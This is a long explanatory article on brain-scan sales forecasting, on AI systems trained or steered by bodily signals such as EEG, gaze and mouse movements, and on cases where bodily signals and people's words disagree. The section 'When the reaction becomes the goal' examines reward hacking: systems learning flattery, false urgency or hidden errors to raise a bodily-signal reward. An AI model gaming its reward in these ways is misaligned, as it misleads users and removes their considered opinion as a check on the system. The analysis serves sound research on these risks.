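The 18% improvement is relative to a forecast based only on market data, such as prices and promotions, according to *When Brain Scans Beat Surveys (and When They Don’t)*, the researchers' own summary in INSEAD Knowledge. The 2021 working paper by Varga and colleagues, an earlier version of the research, defines an improvement as the percentage by which the average error shrinks. If a forecast from market data had an average error of 50%, an 18% improvement would reduce it to 41%.

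The working paper shows how much such a figure depends on the comparison. Its models were trained on 34 products and then used to forecast the weekly sales of 17 newer ones.

| Information in the model | Average error, as a share of actual sales | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Average sales of older products | 84% | – |
| Survey | 81% | 3.3% |
| Market data | 69% | 18.0% |
| Scans | 60% | 28.6% |
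| Scans and survey | 85% | −2.1% |
| Scans and market data | 55% | 34.1% |
| Everything, including participants' purchases | 51% | 38.6% |

The 18.0% in this table is the gain from market data without any scans, and it matches the later 18% only by coincidence. The scans' 28.6% is less impressive than it looks beside the later figure, because it was measured against a very crude forecast. Adding scans to market data reduced the error from 69% to 55%, an improvement of about 20%. That is a useful gain, but a forecast that misses by 55% on average is still poor.

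The working paper's forecasts were also made after the sales had happened. The team scanned participants in the summer of 2018, and the sales ran from November 2016 to January 2018. Only 5% of the people surveyed had bought the newer products, so most participants were probably not just recognising something they already ate. Still, people have more chances to become familiar with popular products than unpopular ones, through advertising or seeing them in a friend's kitchen.

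INSEAD Knowledge reports that the advantage of scans was largest, and statistically significant, for products that customers considered innovative. The researchers suggest that people can describe their liking for familiar things but struggle to predict their response to new ones. This explanation is reasonable, and it would make scans most useful for innovative products, where companies most need help. But dividing 56 products by how innovative they are leaves few in each group, so the finding needs to be repeated with other products.

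The supermarket results only partly fit the theory of shared first reactions. In the working paper, products that produced more activity in the ventral striatum when people first saw them sold less, and the relationship became positive only once the price appeared. If early activity in this region were a widely shared sign of appeal, it should go with higher sales from the start. The model could still use the signal to forecast sales, since a negative relationship is as useful as a positive one if it holds for new products, but the signal is harder to interpret.

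The financial case is uncertain too. INSEAD Knowledge estimates that a scanning study costs about €30,000, twice as much as a survey, and could save the chain about €56,000 a year. The working paper had estimated a saving of €27,171 over four weeks, but it assumed that storing unsold goods costs 20% of their value every week. Retailers normally use a rate of about 20% a year, which would reduce the four-week saving to about €520.

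### Do cheaper measurements work?

Few companies that sell neuromarketing, the use of bodily signals to study customers, rely on fMRI. Varga and colleagues say that most use EEG, often to shorten or adjust advertisements. EEG poorly measures activity in a region as deep as the nucleus accumbens, so the evidence that activity there forecasts markets does not show that an EEG headset can forecast them.

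Some evidence also comes from EEG. Boksem and Smidts (2015) recorded 29 people watching trailers for 18 films. Adding the recordings to what people said about the films improved predictions of American box-office sales. Other teams have used EEG to forecast television audiences and ticket sales. But researchers agree less about what to measure with EEG than with fMRI. Varga and colleagues note that the EEG experiments used different features of the signal, including the strength of particular rhythms, responses at particular moments and similarity between viewers.

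Venkatraman and colleagues (2015) compared several methods on 37 television advertisements whose effect on sales was already known. They surveyed 186 people, scanned 33, and measured gaze, heart rate and skin conductance in 29. In Fuqua School of Business' *Brain Scans Help Predict Ad Success*, Bryan Bollinger, one of the researchers, says that the best single explanation of an advertisement's effectiveness was how much people said they liked it. Of the other methods, fMRI added the most to what the survey already showed. Gaze, heart rate and skin conductance, the cheaper measurements that companies can most easily sell, added less, and none of the methods replaced the survey.

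Even less is known about software that analyzes facial expressions. Karapanagiotis, Krause and Krick (2026) write that there is remarkably little evidence on whether it improves advertising forecasts, and that most research has covered only video advertisements.

### Small samples and interested parties

Varga and colleagues list 15 neuroforecasting studies, averaging about 32 participants each. The small number of products limits these studies more than the small number of participants. Scanning more people gives a more precise average for each song or film, but a researcher with 18 films can still check the forecast against only 18 outcomes. One study used only six chocolate advertisements.

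With so few products, it is easy to find a relationship by luck. The NMSBA, a trade association for neuromarketing, describes a study by the company Unravel Research that tested 16 new biscuits and snack bars on 30 people. The company showed the products in three ways and recorded EEG and gaze. Each recording can yield many measures, such as the time spent looking at a logo or the strength of a brain rhythm. If an analyst tries 20 independent measures that have no real connection with sales, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the analyst reports only that one, it will look to clients like a successful forecast.

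Companies also have little reason to publish their failures. A speaker on The Brainfluence Podcast's *Scientists Get Closer to The “Buy Button” in The Brain* (2015) said that clients rely on the companies' own data, which often remain unpublished because the methods are trade secrets. Baron, Zaltman and Olson (2017) argue that this secrecy leaves little evidence that companies follow good practice, and name neuroscience as one of two areas with strong evidence that companies don't.

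Academic researchers can have commercial interests too. According to The Psychologist, one of the researchers behind the chocolate study worked for the manufacturer, Ferrero, and the paper did not disclose this. *Neural Signals of Video Advertisement Liking* (Chan, Boksem and colleagues, 2024) is a larger study that combined scans of 113 people watching 85 advertisements, which makes chance findings less likely. One member of that team co-founded a neuromarketing company. The study examined how much people liked the advertisements, so it doesn't show whether scans forecast sales better than asking people does.

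A client can protect itself without understanding the secret method. It could ask the company for written sales forecasts for products that have not yet launched, and compare them with forecasts from market data and a survey. The survey need not be large, since in the supermarket study the answers of the 44 people who were scanned predicted as well as those of the 1,451 customers.

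## Can an AI be trained or steered by bodily signals?

An AI system could respond directly to people's reactions by changing its own behaviour. Many AI systems already learn from human feedback, but people mostly give it deliberately, for example by choosing the better of two answers. This takes effort, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Some researchers therefore want to use implicit feedback, which is information about a person's reaction that a system collects without asking for it.

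### From a signal to a reward

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, receives numbers called rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. Choosing the rewards is often difficult. If a robot arm earns a reward only when it puts a can in the right place, it may never do so by luck, and then it has nothing to learn from. A person watching the arm could provide feedback on every move, and a bodily signal might allow them to do this without pressing a button each time. The process has four steps:

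1. A person wearing sensors watches the robot make a move.
2. A decoder turns the recording into a probability, *p*, that the person noticed an error.
3. The program converts *p* into a number and adds it to the reward for the task.
4. The learning algorithm updates the robot's rule for choosing actions, and the robot moves again.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, write the third step as

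total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − *p*)

where α is a weight that sets how much the signal counts. Suppose α is 0.3. If the decoder gives a 90% probability of an error, the robot loses 0.12 from its reward. At 20% it gains 0.09, and at 50% nothing changes, so the signal has no effect when the decoder has no idea.

The signal here is the error-related potential, an EEG response that occurs when a person notices a mistake, either their own or a machine's. It suits the purpose because it is involuntary and appears quickly enough for a program to link it to a particular move.

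Other bodily signals can also serve as rewards. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier systems that learned from facial expressions and gestures, including one that used decoded emotions such as "happy" and "sad" as positive and negative rewards. A reward based on facial expressions has all the weaknesses of reading emotions from faces, and a person who cannot move their face gives no feedback.

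### Who was watching the robot?

In 2017, researchers in Bremen, Germany, showed that a robot could learn from error-related potentials in the EEG of a person watching it. Seven people taught a real robot arm the meaning of three hand gestures. After each gesture, the arm moved left, right or forward, and its only reward came from a decoder that checked the person's EEG for signs that the arm had moved the wrong way.

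The decoder's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on erroneous and correct moves) was 90%, compared with about 60% for chance. Individual results ranged from 73% to 98%. In an experiment with a simulated arm and seven participants, two of whom were also in the other experiment, balanced accuracy was 91%, and the arm made fewer mistakes in the second half of the session than in the first.

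This is the best evidence that the method can work, although the task was easy. The arm had only three actions to choose from, and the learning algorithm usually started with a few examples of each gesture and perfect feedback on them. The decoder had also been trained on each participant's own EEG, recorded in an earlier session while they watched the robot make deliberate mistakes. Missed errors still caused problems because the program treated a move as correct whenever the decoder found no error response. With the real arm, the robot performed worst for the two people whose error responses the decoder missed most often.

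Later experiments have used harder tasks, but without people watching the robot as it learned. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated arm to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. The EEG came from an older public dataset, in which 12 people had watched a robot that sometimes made errors. For each person, the researchers used a decoder trained on the other 11, and its accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the EEG reward and 54% with a detailed, hand-designed reward. It never succeeded with only a reward for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

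Kim, Shin and Jang used the same recordings with a different simulated task and varied the weight, α.

| Weight given to the EEG (α) | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

A moderate weight seems to help and a high one seems to hurt, but the standard deviations of the success rates were between 32 and 45 percentage points, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance. The best weight also depends on the task and the formula. In the can experiment, the arm did best at 0.7, the highest weight the researchers tried.

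Both results are hard to interpret as evidence about human feedback, because a stored recording cannot react to a new move. Both papers describe streaming the recordings to the decoder, but neither explains how the researchers matched them to the arm's moves. If the software played an "error" recording whenever the arm made a bad move, it must already have had a rule for recognising bad moves, and the EEG only made that rule less accurate. If it played the recordings regardless of the arm's moves, they contained no information about those moves, and the improvement needs another explanation.

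### Blood oxygen and new people

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) used fNIRS to record blood oxygen at the front of the brain in 25 people. The participants watched or controlled a simulated robot arm, a landing spacecraft, or the bird in the game Flappy Bird. In the watching tasks, the software played well for a while and then, by design, played badly. The decoder had to tell good play from bad using the recordings.

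When the decoder had trained on other recordings from the same people, its average F1 score was between 0.61 and 0.72, depending on the task, where guessing would score 0.50. On new people it scored between 0.44 and 0.54, essentially no better than guessing. Training it further on a fifth of the new person's data raised the range to between 0.52 and 0.57. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025), an earlier paper on the project, reports that most decoders also transferred poorly from one task to another.

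The higher scores may be inflated. The researchers cut the data into windows of about five to seven seconds, starting a new one every second or two, so neighbouring windows shared much of their data. If they split the windows at random between training and testing, the training data would have included much of each test window. The first snack decoder had a similar problem, because it was tested on snacks that had been used to train it.

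In 2026 Santaniello and colleagues used such decoders, with stored recordings from 21 people, to help train a simulated arm. Adding the decoded signal to the reward, as in the formula above, made little or no difference, but adding it to the program's estimates of how much reward each action would eventually bring did help. The benefit shrank when the researchers deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, which is good evidence that the arm was learning from that output and not from an accident of the set-up.

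But this doesn't show that the arm needed brain signals. The dataset already listed how good each recorded move was, and the decoder had learned to reproduce that list imperfectly, so the researchers could have given the arm the list itself. Brain feedback would be worth having only where no such list exists, such as when people disagree about what the robot should do, but a decoder would be hardest to train in those cases.

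### Generate, check and refine

A bodily signal can also steer an AI without retraining it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this with image generators in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, hoping to help people who cannot easily speak or type, such as some people with motor neurone disease.

The researchers first collected data from ten healthy young adults, each of whom judged 130 images. In each trial, the participant read a prompt, saw an image made from it, and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. The participant then judged the same image again, and the researchers discarded the trial if the two answers differed. The best decoder predicted the answer correctly 80.68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

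The system then uses the decoder in a loop:

1. The image generator makes a picture from the person's prompt.
2. The person looks at it, and the decoder estimates from their EEG how likely they are to be satisfied.
3. If the estimate is at least 50%, the system accepts the picture and stops.
4. Otherwise, a second AI model criticises the picture and rewrites the prompt, and the loop starts again, with a limit of five revisions.

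The decoder provides no information about what is wrong with a picture. It only determines whether the system tries again.

### What 80% accuracy does to 100 images

Suppose the decoder correctly classifies 80% of the pictures a person likes and 80% of those they dislike. If the person likes 50 of 100 pictures, the system would accept 40 of those and 10 that the person dislikes. It would redo the other 50, including 10 that the person likes. The table also shows the results for a better generator.

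| Pictures the person likes, out of 100 | Liked and accepted | Disliked but accepted | Disliked and redone | Liked but redone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 80 | 64 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 95 | 76 | 1 | 4 | 19 |

In the last row, 19 of the 23 revisions replace a picture the person liked. So a decoder with fixed accuracy becomes less useful as the generator improves. Likewise, if a robot rarely makes mistakes, most of the errors a decoder reports will be false alarms.

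Repeated checks also give the system more chances to accept a bad picture. If the generator can't produce what the person wants, each picture still has a 20% chance of acceptance. Over five checks, the chance of accepting at least one bad picture is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) if the decoder's mistakes are independent.

The accuracy may be below 80% in practice, because discarding the inconsistent answers removed many of the pictures that people were unsure about, and a real user will be unsure about some. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that performance is limited when the decoder has no data from the person using it.

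Another difficulty is that the decoder relied on a button press to locate the right stretch of EEG. It used the signal from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the press. The researchers left out the final 0.3 seconds so that the decoder would not simply detect a hand about to move. This seems to have worked, because accuracy was highest between two seconds and one second before the press, and it fell least when they removed the sensors over the brain's movement areas. But the people Zhang and colleagues hope to help cannot press a button, so a system for them would need some other way to find the moment of judgement.

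### Did the EEG improve the pictures?

Viewers found 64.8% of the first pictures from GPT-4o's image generator satisfactory, and 92.4% of those at the end of the loop. With Stable Diffusion XL, an older open model, the share rose from 3.3% to 27.6%.

These comparisons don't show what the EEG contributed. The second AI model was told to fix anything that didn't match the prompt, so it would have tried to do that whatever triggered the revision. Scores rose steadily from one round to the next, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the EEG was guiding the process, but one would expect the same from an AI model that corrects a picture five times. A comparison with a loop that triggered the same number of revisions at random would show whether the EEG improved the results.

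### Feedback on text

Researchers have also tried using EEG to improve reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers use these predictions to train chatbots. In *VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, researchers recorded the EEG of 21 people as they compared pairs of answers from AI models that handle both pictures and text. Adding the EEG to existing reward models did not improve their predictions. Real EEG did better than random noise, so it contained some information about people's preferences, but apparently little that the combined model could use beyond what the reward models already had.

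In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) trained a decoder to tell which of two sentences from film reviews was more positive, using EEG recordings of 12 people reading about 400 such sentences. The decoder was right 79.3% of the time from the text alone and 82.9% with the EEG as well. Replacing the EEG with random noise reduced accuracy to 75.4%. The EEG therefore added some useful information, though most of what the decoder needed was in the text.

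Harada and Oseki then used the decoder's choices to train a small language model to write positive reviews. The model did about as well as one trained on people's explicit ratings. This is a fair test of whether EEG can replace a rating in principle, but the study defined the "preferred" sentence as the more positive one. A reader could dislike a film that a review praises, or enjoy a savage review more than a kind one, and the positive sentence would still count as the correct choice.

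Harada and Oseki also describe GazeReward, a reward model published in 2025 by Angela Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, which does not require recording anyone's gaze. Another model predicted where people would look as they read each answer, and the reward model used those predictions. Predicted gaze may well help a reward model by highlighting the parts of a text that readers usually dwell on. But it depends only on the text and on how earlier readers behaved, so it cannot show how a particular person reacted to a particular answer.

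### Gaze, mouse and the wish to finish reading

Chang and colleagues used ordinary webcams to collect real gaze from 59 online workers, and also recorded their mouse movements. The workers asked chatbots about topics they had chosen, such as subjects they had heard of but did not know well. In 695 cases a worker compared two answers side by side. Models that used only the text picked the preferred answer about 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. A model that also used gaze and mouse movements was right 64% of the time.

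The second figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most informative measurements using all the data, including the comparisons later used for testing. With every measurement included, accuracy was 61%.

Mouse movements were more informative than gaze, partly because people have to scroll to read a long answer. Someone who likes an answer tends to read it to the end, and their scrolling shows how far they got. Gaze mattered more for short answers, which people can read without touching the mouse.

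Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models and had another AI model score the results out of 10. The table shows how much the average score rose after this training.

| Source of the preferences | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| What the workers said they preferred | 0.11 |
| Prediction from text only | 0.12 |
| Prediction from text, gaze and mouse | 0.19 |
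| Prediction from text and mouse | 0.35 |

The training methods differed, so the last row does not show that mouse data are better evidence of what people want than their own answers. Each prediction came with a confidence level, so training could give more weight to the confident ones, but the workers' answers had no confidence levels. Chang and colleagues think this explains the poor result for the workers' answers. They also suggest that the model with gaze learned some of the errors in the webcam data.

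### What the decoders learned to predict

The decoders in these experiments learned from quite different labels.

| System | Source of the signal | What the decoder learned to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Arm that learned gestures | People watching live | Whether the arm had followed the command |
| Simulated arms with EEG | Stored recordings | Whether a robot had made an error in an earlier experiment |
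| Simulated arm with fNIRS | Stored recordings | Whether a move was close to the best one |
| Image generator | People watching live | Whether the person would press "satisfied" |
| Film reviews | Stored recordings | Whether a sentence was positive |
| Chatbot answers | Stored recordings | Which answer the person would mark as better |

Only the image and chatbot decoders learned to predict the person's own opinion, and both were trained on opinions the person had stated. A perfect decoder of this kind would do as well as asking the person every time. That could save a great deal of effort and might help someone who finds it hard to answer, but it would not reveal a want that the person would have failed to report.

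The other decoders were trained on a standard that was not the participant's own. In the fNIRS experiments, the standard came from programs that played the game nearly perfectly, and Santaniello and colleagues note that the resulting labels may not match the participant's judgement. For example, a viewer might be amused when Flappy Bird hits a pipe, especially since participants found some of the games boring to watch. The decoder would be trained to classify that amusement as a response to bad play.

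### Noticing an error and disliking the result

Error-related potentials are also limited because people can notice an error without disliking the result. A hotel guest given a better room than they booked may realise it is a mistake and be delighted. People can also dislike a result when nothing has gone wrong, as when a holiday goes exactly as planned but is dull.

The error response depends on what the person expected or intended, so it worked well in Bremen, where participants knew which way they had told the arm to move. If they signalled left and the arm went right, an error response was good evidence that the arm had not done what they wanted at that moment, though it would not have shown whether moving left was a good idea.

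Kim and colleagues suggest that the arm that carried the can learned people's unstated preferences, such as keeping a comfortable distance from nearby objects, and that this is why it took less direct routes than the arm with the hand-designed reward. This is possible, but the experiment could not test it, because the researchers scored the arm against a path they had chosen in advance, and no user saw how it moved or said whether they liked it.

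### When the reaction becomes the goal

A system rewarded for producing a bodily reaction may learn to produce it in ways that have little to do with what people want. The experiments above provide some evidence of this kind of problem, but the concern still rests mostly on argument.

The clearest example comes from Harada and Oseki, whose model learned to write positive sentences even when continuing a negative one. Given an opening that questioned whether a film needed to last 77 minutes, it wrote "Absolutely!" and went on to praise the players of a "great team". The original model continued negative openings more naturally. Training had increased what the reward measured, but the review no longer made sense.

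Kim, Shin and Jang's results suggest another way this could happen, because an arm that attempts little makes few visible errors. At the highest weight, their arm had the fewest collisions but also the fewest successes, which they attribute to excessive caution. However, it is again uncertain how the stored EEG was connected to the arm's moves.

The models that Chang and colleagues trained with mouse data wrote shorter answers than before, averaging about 203 words or word-pieces instead of 229, and the AI judge preferred the new answers. This is some evidence against the concern that a chatbot rewarded for holding people's attention might write longer and longer answers. But the models had a single round of training on stored preferences, without live readers, so they had no chance to learn what would keep someone scrolling. The arm in Bremen did learn from live reactions, but it had only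 three possible moves, so it could hardly have learned to manipulate anyone.

The argument that a more capable system would do worse starts from the fact that every bodily signal has several causes. Suppose a person's reaction to an answer is the sum of two independent parts, one for how useful the answer is and one for how exciting it is. Both parts follow a bell curve, and excitement has four times the variance of usefulness. If a system picks answers whose reactions are 10 points above average, on average only 2 of those points come from usefulness and the other 8 from excitement. Selecting more strictly does not change these proportions.

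That calculation only covers choosing among answers the system already gives. Training can also lead it to new kinds of answers, including some that are exciting but useless. A travel assistant rewarded for raising skin conductance could learn to warn customers that the last room is about to go, since both alarm and delight make palms sweat. If the reward came from smiles, compliments might earn more reward than good advice. Because unfamiliar things attract attention, a system trained on EEG signs of attention could learn to produce increasingly strange pictures.

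A reward based on error-related potentials penalises only the errors that people notice, so a cleaning robot could get as much reward for pushing dust under the sofa as for removing it.

Deliberate feedback can also go wrong in this way, since people click thumbs-up on flattery. Someone who notices the flattery can decide not to click, but they have little control over whether their palms sweat. Using bodily signals as the reward therefore removes one way for a person's considered opinion to correct the system.

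Developers can limit the risk by giving the signal a small weight, or by using it only to prompt a question such as "Shall I try again?" They can also test for the problem with a measure that is not part of the reward. For the travel assistant, they could ask customers a month after their holiday whether they were glad they had booked it. If skin conductance kept rising during training while fewer customers said yes, the assistant would have learned to excite people rather than give them what they wanted.

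## What happens when the body and the person's words disagree?

Suppose the phone's owner says they aren't interested in the holiday, but their palms sweat whenever the beach appears on the screen. A travel company might conclude that the sweat shows what they really want. But such a disagreement can have at least four causes, and in only one of them is the person's statement wrong:

- The signal measures something other than what the person is talking about. Psychologists would say that it measures the wrong construct.
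- The person is in conflict, and feels drawn to something that they have decided against.
- The report is faulty, because the person is hiding something or has misunderstood their own state.
- The measurement is too noisy, or somebody has compared it with the words in a way that hides a real connection.

### Sexual arousal

For decades, researchers have compared bodily signals of sexual arousal with people's own reports of it. In a typical experiment, participants watch a neutral film and then an erotic one. A gauge measures changes in the size of a man's penis. For women, a probe about the size of a tampon shines light on the vaginal wall and measures how much is reflected, which indicates blood flow. Participants also rate how aroused they feel.

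In 2010 Meredith Chivers and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 132 such studies, with 2,505 women and 1,918 men. The average correlation between genital response and reported arousal was .66 for men and .26 for women. If both follow a bell curve, knowing only whether a person's genital response was above average would let you correctly guess whether their reported arousal was above average about 73% of the time for men and 58% for women.

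The figures vary widely with the method, but many people took the low figure for women to mean that women are out of touch with their bodies.

| Studies included | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | .66 | .26 |
| Studies that tested both sexes | .66 | .44 |
| Studies that varied the type of sexual material | .60 | .49 |
| Studies that collected ratings during the material, not afterwards | .44 | .30 |
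| Studies that compared each person only with themselves | .91 | .43 |

Some of these rows include only a few studies, but there are good reasons to expect the differences. If everyone watches the same film, their responses may vary too little to produce a strong correlation. The probe's readings also have no absolute scale, so it is fairer to compare each woman with herself than with other women. The correlation also depends on the instrument, averaging .55 in studies that measured women's genital temperature and .27 in those that used the most common measure of blood flow.

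How arousal is measured therefore explains part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. Men still had the higher correlation in every row, although the gap was not always statistically significant. In a later experiment, *Genital and Subjective Sexual Arousal in Androphilic Women and Gynephilic Men*, the correlation between genital and self-reported arousal was .57 for men attracted to women and .43 for women attracted to men.

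Individual women also differ greatly from the average. In *The Relationship between Subjective and Physiological Sexual Arousal in Women* (Handy, Freihart and Meston, 2020), 55 women moved a computer mouse throughout a film to show how aroused they felt, from 0 to 7, while a probe measured their blood flow. About half had concerns about their ability to become aroused. Blood flow and reported arousal were related overall, but the strength of the relationship varied greatly between women, both with and without such concerns. The true variation may be even larger, because the researchers excluded 12 other women whose blood flow fell during the film.

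Meston and Stanton (2018), in *Desynchrony Between Subjective and Genital Sexual Arousal in Women*, explain that some women's feelings of arousal track their genital response almost exactly, while other women's have no connection with it. For the second group, the relationship with a partner, the setting or feelings about their own body may matter more. Meston and Stanton see no evidence that low agreement is a problem that needs treatment.

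They also describe an experiment in which women told to pay attention to their bodily changes showed closer agreement than women who weren't. So some women may not notice a response they could notice if they tried. But failing to notice increased blood flow is different from being wrong about feeling aroused.

### A physical response shows neither desire nor consent

Erection, lubrication and orgasm can all occur during sexual assault, as *Victim Sexual Arousal During Nonconsensual Sex* (2024) found in a review of eight articles and one book with data on 136 male and 250 female survivors. The sources' methods differed too much for the reviewers to estimate how often this happens. The Brotto Lab, a sexual health research group in Canada, describes a 2004 review that put the figure at 4–5% but relied heavily on anecdotes and clinical reports. Any count of reported cases is likely to be too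 low because survivors may keep such responses secret out of shame, as *A Qualitative Investigation of Unwanted Arousal During Rape* (2026) points out.

A physical sexual response does not show that a person wanted what happened, enjoyed it or agreed to it. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Rape and Sexual Offences*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, people can show signs similar to arousal in response to non-consensual, traumatic or painful stimulation. The guidance defines consent as agreeing by choice, with the freedom and capacity to make that choice.

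Treating a survivor's physical response as agreement is the clearest case of a wrong construct. Even a perfect measurement would show only blood flow, and no level of blood flow amounts to agreement. A survivor who says "I didn't want it" is not contradicting the physical response, because the statement is about what the survivor wanted. The smartwatch stress scores described earlier involve a similar confusion, with far less serious consequences.

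### Drug cues in people who are trying to stop

People with an addiction often react strongly to sights, smells or places they associate with the drug, which researchers call cue reactivity. Someone who has given up drinking may feel a craving when they see a beer advertisement, and their heart and brain may respond too.

The largest meta-analysis, Vafaie and Kober's *Association of drug cues and craving with drug use and relapse* (2022), found that such reactions help predict later drug use. It combined 656 results from 237 studies with 51,788 participants. Stronger signs of craving, or exposure to cues, went with roughly double the odds of later use or relapse (pooled odds ratio 2.05). An odds ratio of 2.05 would raise a 50% chance of relapse to about 67%, and a 10% chance to about 19%.

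Vafaie and Kober got that figure by pooling four kinds of evidence: exposure to cues, bodily reactions to cues, the craving people reported after seeing cues, and the craving they reported at other times. It therefore doesn't measure how well bodily signals alone predict relapse. Two of the four kinds are self-reports, so people's words can also warn of a relapse.

Some researchers hope that bodily signals will be more reliable than words. *Association of Neural Responses to Drug Cues With Subsequent Relapse* (MacNiven, Jensen and colleagues, 2018) notes that self-reports and other conventional measures do not reliably identify which stimulant users are most likely to relapse. In *Cue reactivity and its relation to craving and relapse in alcohol dependence*, Witteman, Post and colleagues (2015) showed advertisements for alcohol and soft drinks to 80 patients in detoxification treatment and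 recorded their heart rate variability and reported craving. According to *Elements of Neuroanthropology*, only the bodily reactions were related to later relapse. But the same article describes the wider findings on cues and relapse as mixed, and one study of 80 patients is weak evidence compared with 237 studies in which reported craving was also predictive.

The evidence from brain scans is promising but limited. Evohr, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Cue-Elicited Brain Activity and Treatment Outcomes in Substance Use Disorders*, combined 51 fMRI studies of people receiving treatment. Only 14 of these, with 456 participants, tested whether the brain's response to drug cues before treatment was related to later outcomes such as abstinence or relapse. Patients with less activity in the insula and parts of the cingulate cortex tended to do better, but so did patients with more activity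 in another part of the cingulate cortex. A statistical check also found signs of selective reporting for some of the regions.

The insula result is also hard to interpret. Higher insula activity before treatment was associated with worse outcomes, which can include taking the drug again, but in the shopping experiment by Knutson and colleagues it was associated with decisions not to buy.

A result about groups of patients also does not show what will happen to a particular patient. Sangchooli, Wüstenberg and colleagues (2024) report in *Parameter space and potential for biomarker development* that 25 years of fMRI research on drug cues had produced no measure approved for clinical use or for developing treatments.

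Even if a measure correctly predicted that a patient who says "I want to stop drinking" would drink within a month, it would not show that the patient was lying. People can sincerely want to stop and still feel an urge they cannot always resist. The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge argue that repeated drug use can strengthen this urge without making the drug any more pleasant. If so, the measure might predict behaviour that the person neither endorses nor much enjoys.

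A decoder trained on behaviour would count every relapse as evidence that the signal was right and the patient's statement was wrong. A clinic could use the decoder's predictions to offer extra support before a difficult weekend, but an alcohol company could also use them to choose when to advertise.

Evohr and colleagues found that responses to drug cues in several brain regions, including the insula, fell during treatment, and fell more in patients who received an active treatment than in comparison groups. A strong response at the start of treatment is therefore not evidence of a fixed, hidden preference for the drug.

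### Dieters and the value signal

A study of dieters by Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel (2009) shows that it is too simple to treat brain signals as impulse and words as self-control, as research on addiction might suggest. They scanned 37 dieters who were making real choices about food. Participants first rated foods for taste and, separately, for health. The researchers then picked a food that the participant had rated as neutral on both, and asked the participant to choose between it and each of the others.

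The researchers divided the dieters by their choices. Nineteen showed self-control, often turning down foods that were tasty but unhealthy. The other 18 mostly chose by taste. In both groups, activity in the vmPFC, one of the brain's value regions, rose with how strongly people preferred a food when choosing. This activity reflected both health and taste in the self-controlled group, but only taste in the other group.

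So the value signal can reflect a person's long-term aims. When the self-controlled dieters refused a chocolate bar, the signal did not reveal a hidden wish for it. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is further to the side of the brain, was more active when people used self-control, and Hare and colleagues proposed that it adjusts the value signal to take account of health. Their scans were consistent with this but could not prove it, because they showed only that activity in the two regions was related.

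The researchers had sorted people by whether health affected their choices, and they examined a region whose activity usually follows choices, so one would expect health to affect the signal in the people whose choices it affected. A later experiment by Hare and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same people to think about health on some trials and not on others. Thinking about health led to healthier choices and made the value signal reflect health more strongly.

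The group who chose by taste were also dieting, so many of them presumably endorsed cutting down on unhealthy food, yet their value signal did not reflect this. The signal reflected what each group was going to choose, whether or not the choice matched their aims, so a scan of a dieter who chose the chocolate would not reveal whether they regretted it.

### Attraction on a high bridge

People can also be wrong about why their hearts are racing. In 1974, the psychologists Donald Dutton and Arthur Aron published a study of men crossing a narrow, swaying footbridge high above a canyon near Vancouver. An attractive woman stopped the men on the bridge, asked them to write a short story about a picture, and offered her phone number in case they wanted to know more about the research. She did the same with men on a solid, low bridge nearby.

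Of the men who accepted the female interviewer's phone number, 9 of 18 from the high bridge called her, compared with 2 of 16 from the low one. The men on the high bridge also wrote stories with more sexual content. When the interviewer was a man, the bridge made little difference. Dutton and Aron suggested that the men had mistaken some of their fear for attraction, an error psychologists call misattribution of arousal.

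The numbers were small, and men who choose to cross a frightening bridge may also be bolder about calling strangers. Dutton and Aron tried to deal with the second problem by comparing men who were still on the high bridge with men who had crossed it and had time to calm down. Thirteen of the 20 men still on the bridge called, compared with 7 of the 23 who had crossed it.

Later experiments supported the effect more than the explanation. In 1981 Gregory White and colleagues had men run on the spot for either two minutes or 15 seconds, then watch a video of a woman. The men who had run for longer liked her more if she was made up to look attractive, and less if she was made up to look unattractive. Arousal therefore seemed to strengthen whatever reaction the men would have had anyway. A 1998 meta-analysis by Craig Foster and colleagues found that arousal increased attraction even when people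 could easily tell where the arousal had come from. If so, a mistake about the cause can't be the whole explanation.

A man on a high bridge has a fast pulse and says that he finds his interviewer attractive, so his body and his words appear to agree. A system that checked one against the other would become more confident that he is attracted. But his pulse may be a response to the drop below him, in which case it is no evidence of attraction.

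A want that results from misattribution can still be real. The men who telephoned the woman did want to speak to her, at least by then, whatever had caused the feeling. They may have been wrong about its cause, and about how attracted they would have been on solid ground.

### What is a national park worth?

In the cases above, the body reacted to something the person had rejected, or for a reason they had misunderstood. The expected signal can also be missing when people say they value something.

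Economists often need to know how much people value things that nobody buys, such as clean air or a wilderness most people will never visit. In a method called contingent valuation, they describe a proposal and ask people how much they would pay for it. Officials and courts have used these surveys to estimate the damage from disasters like the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska.

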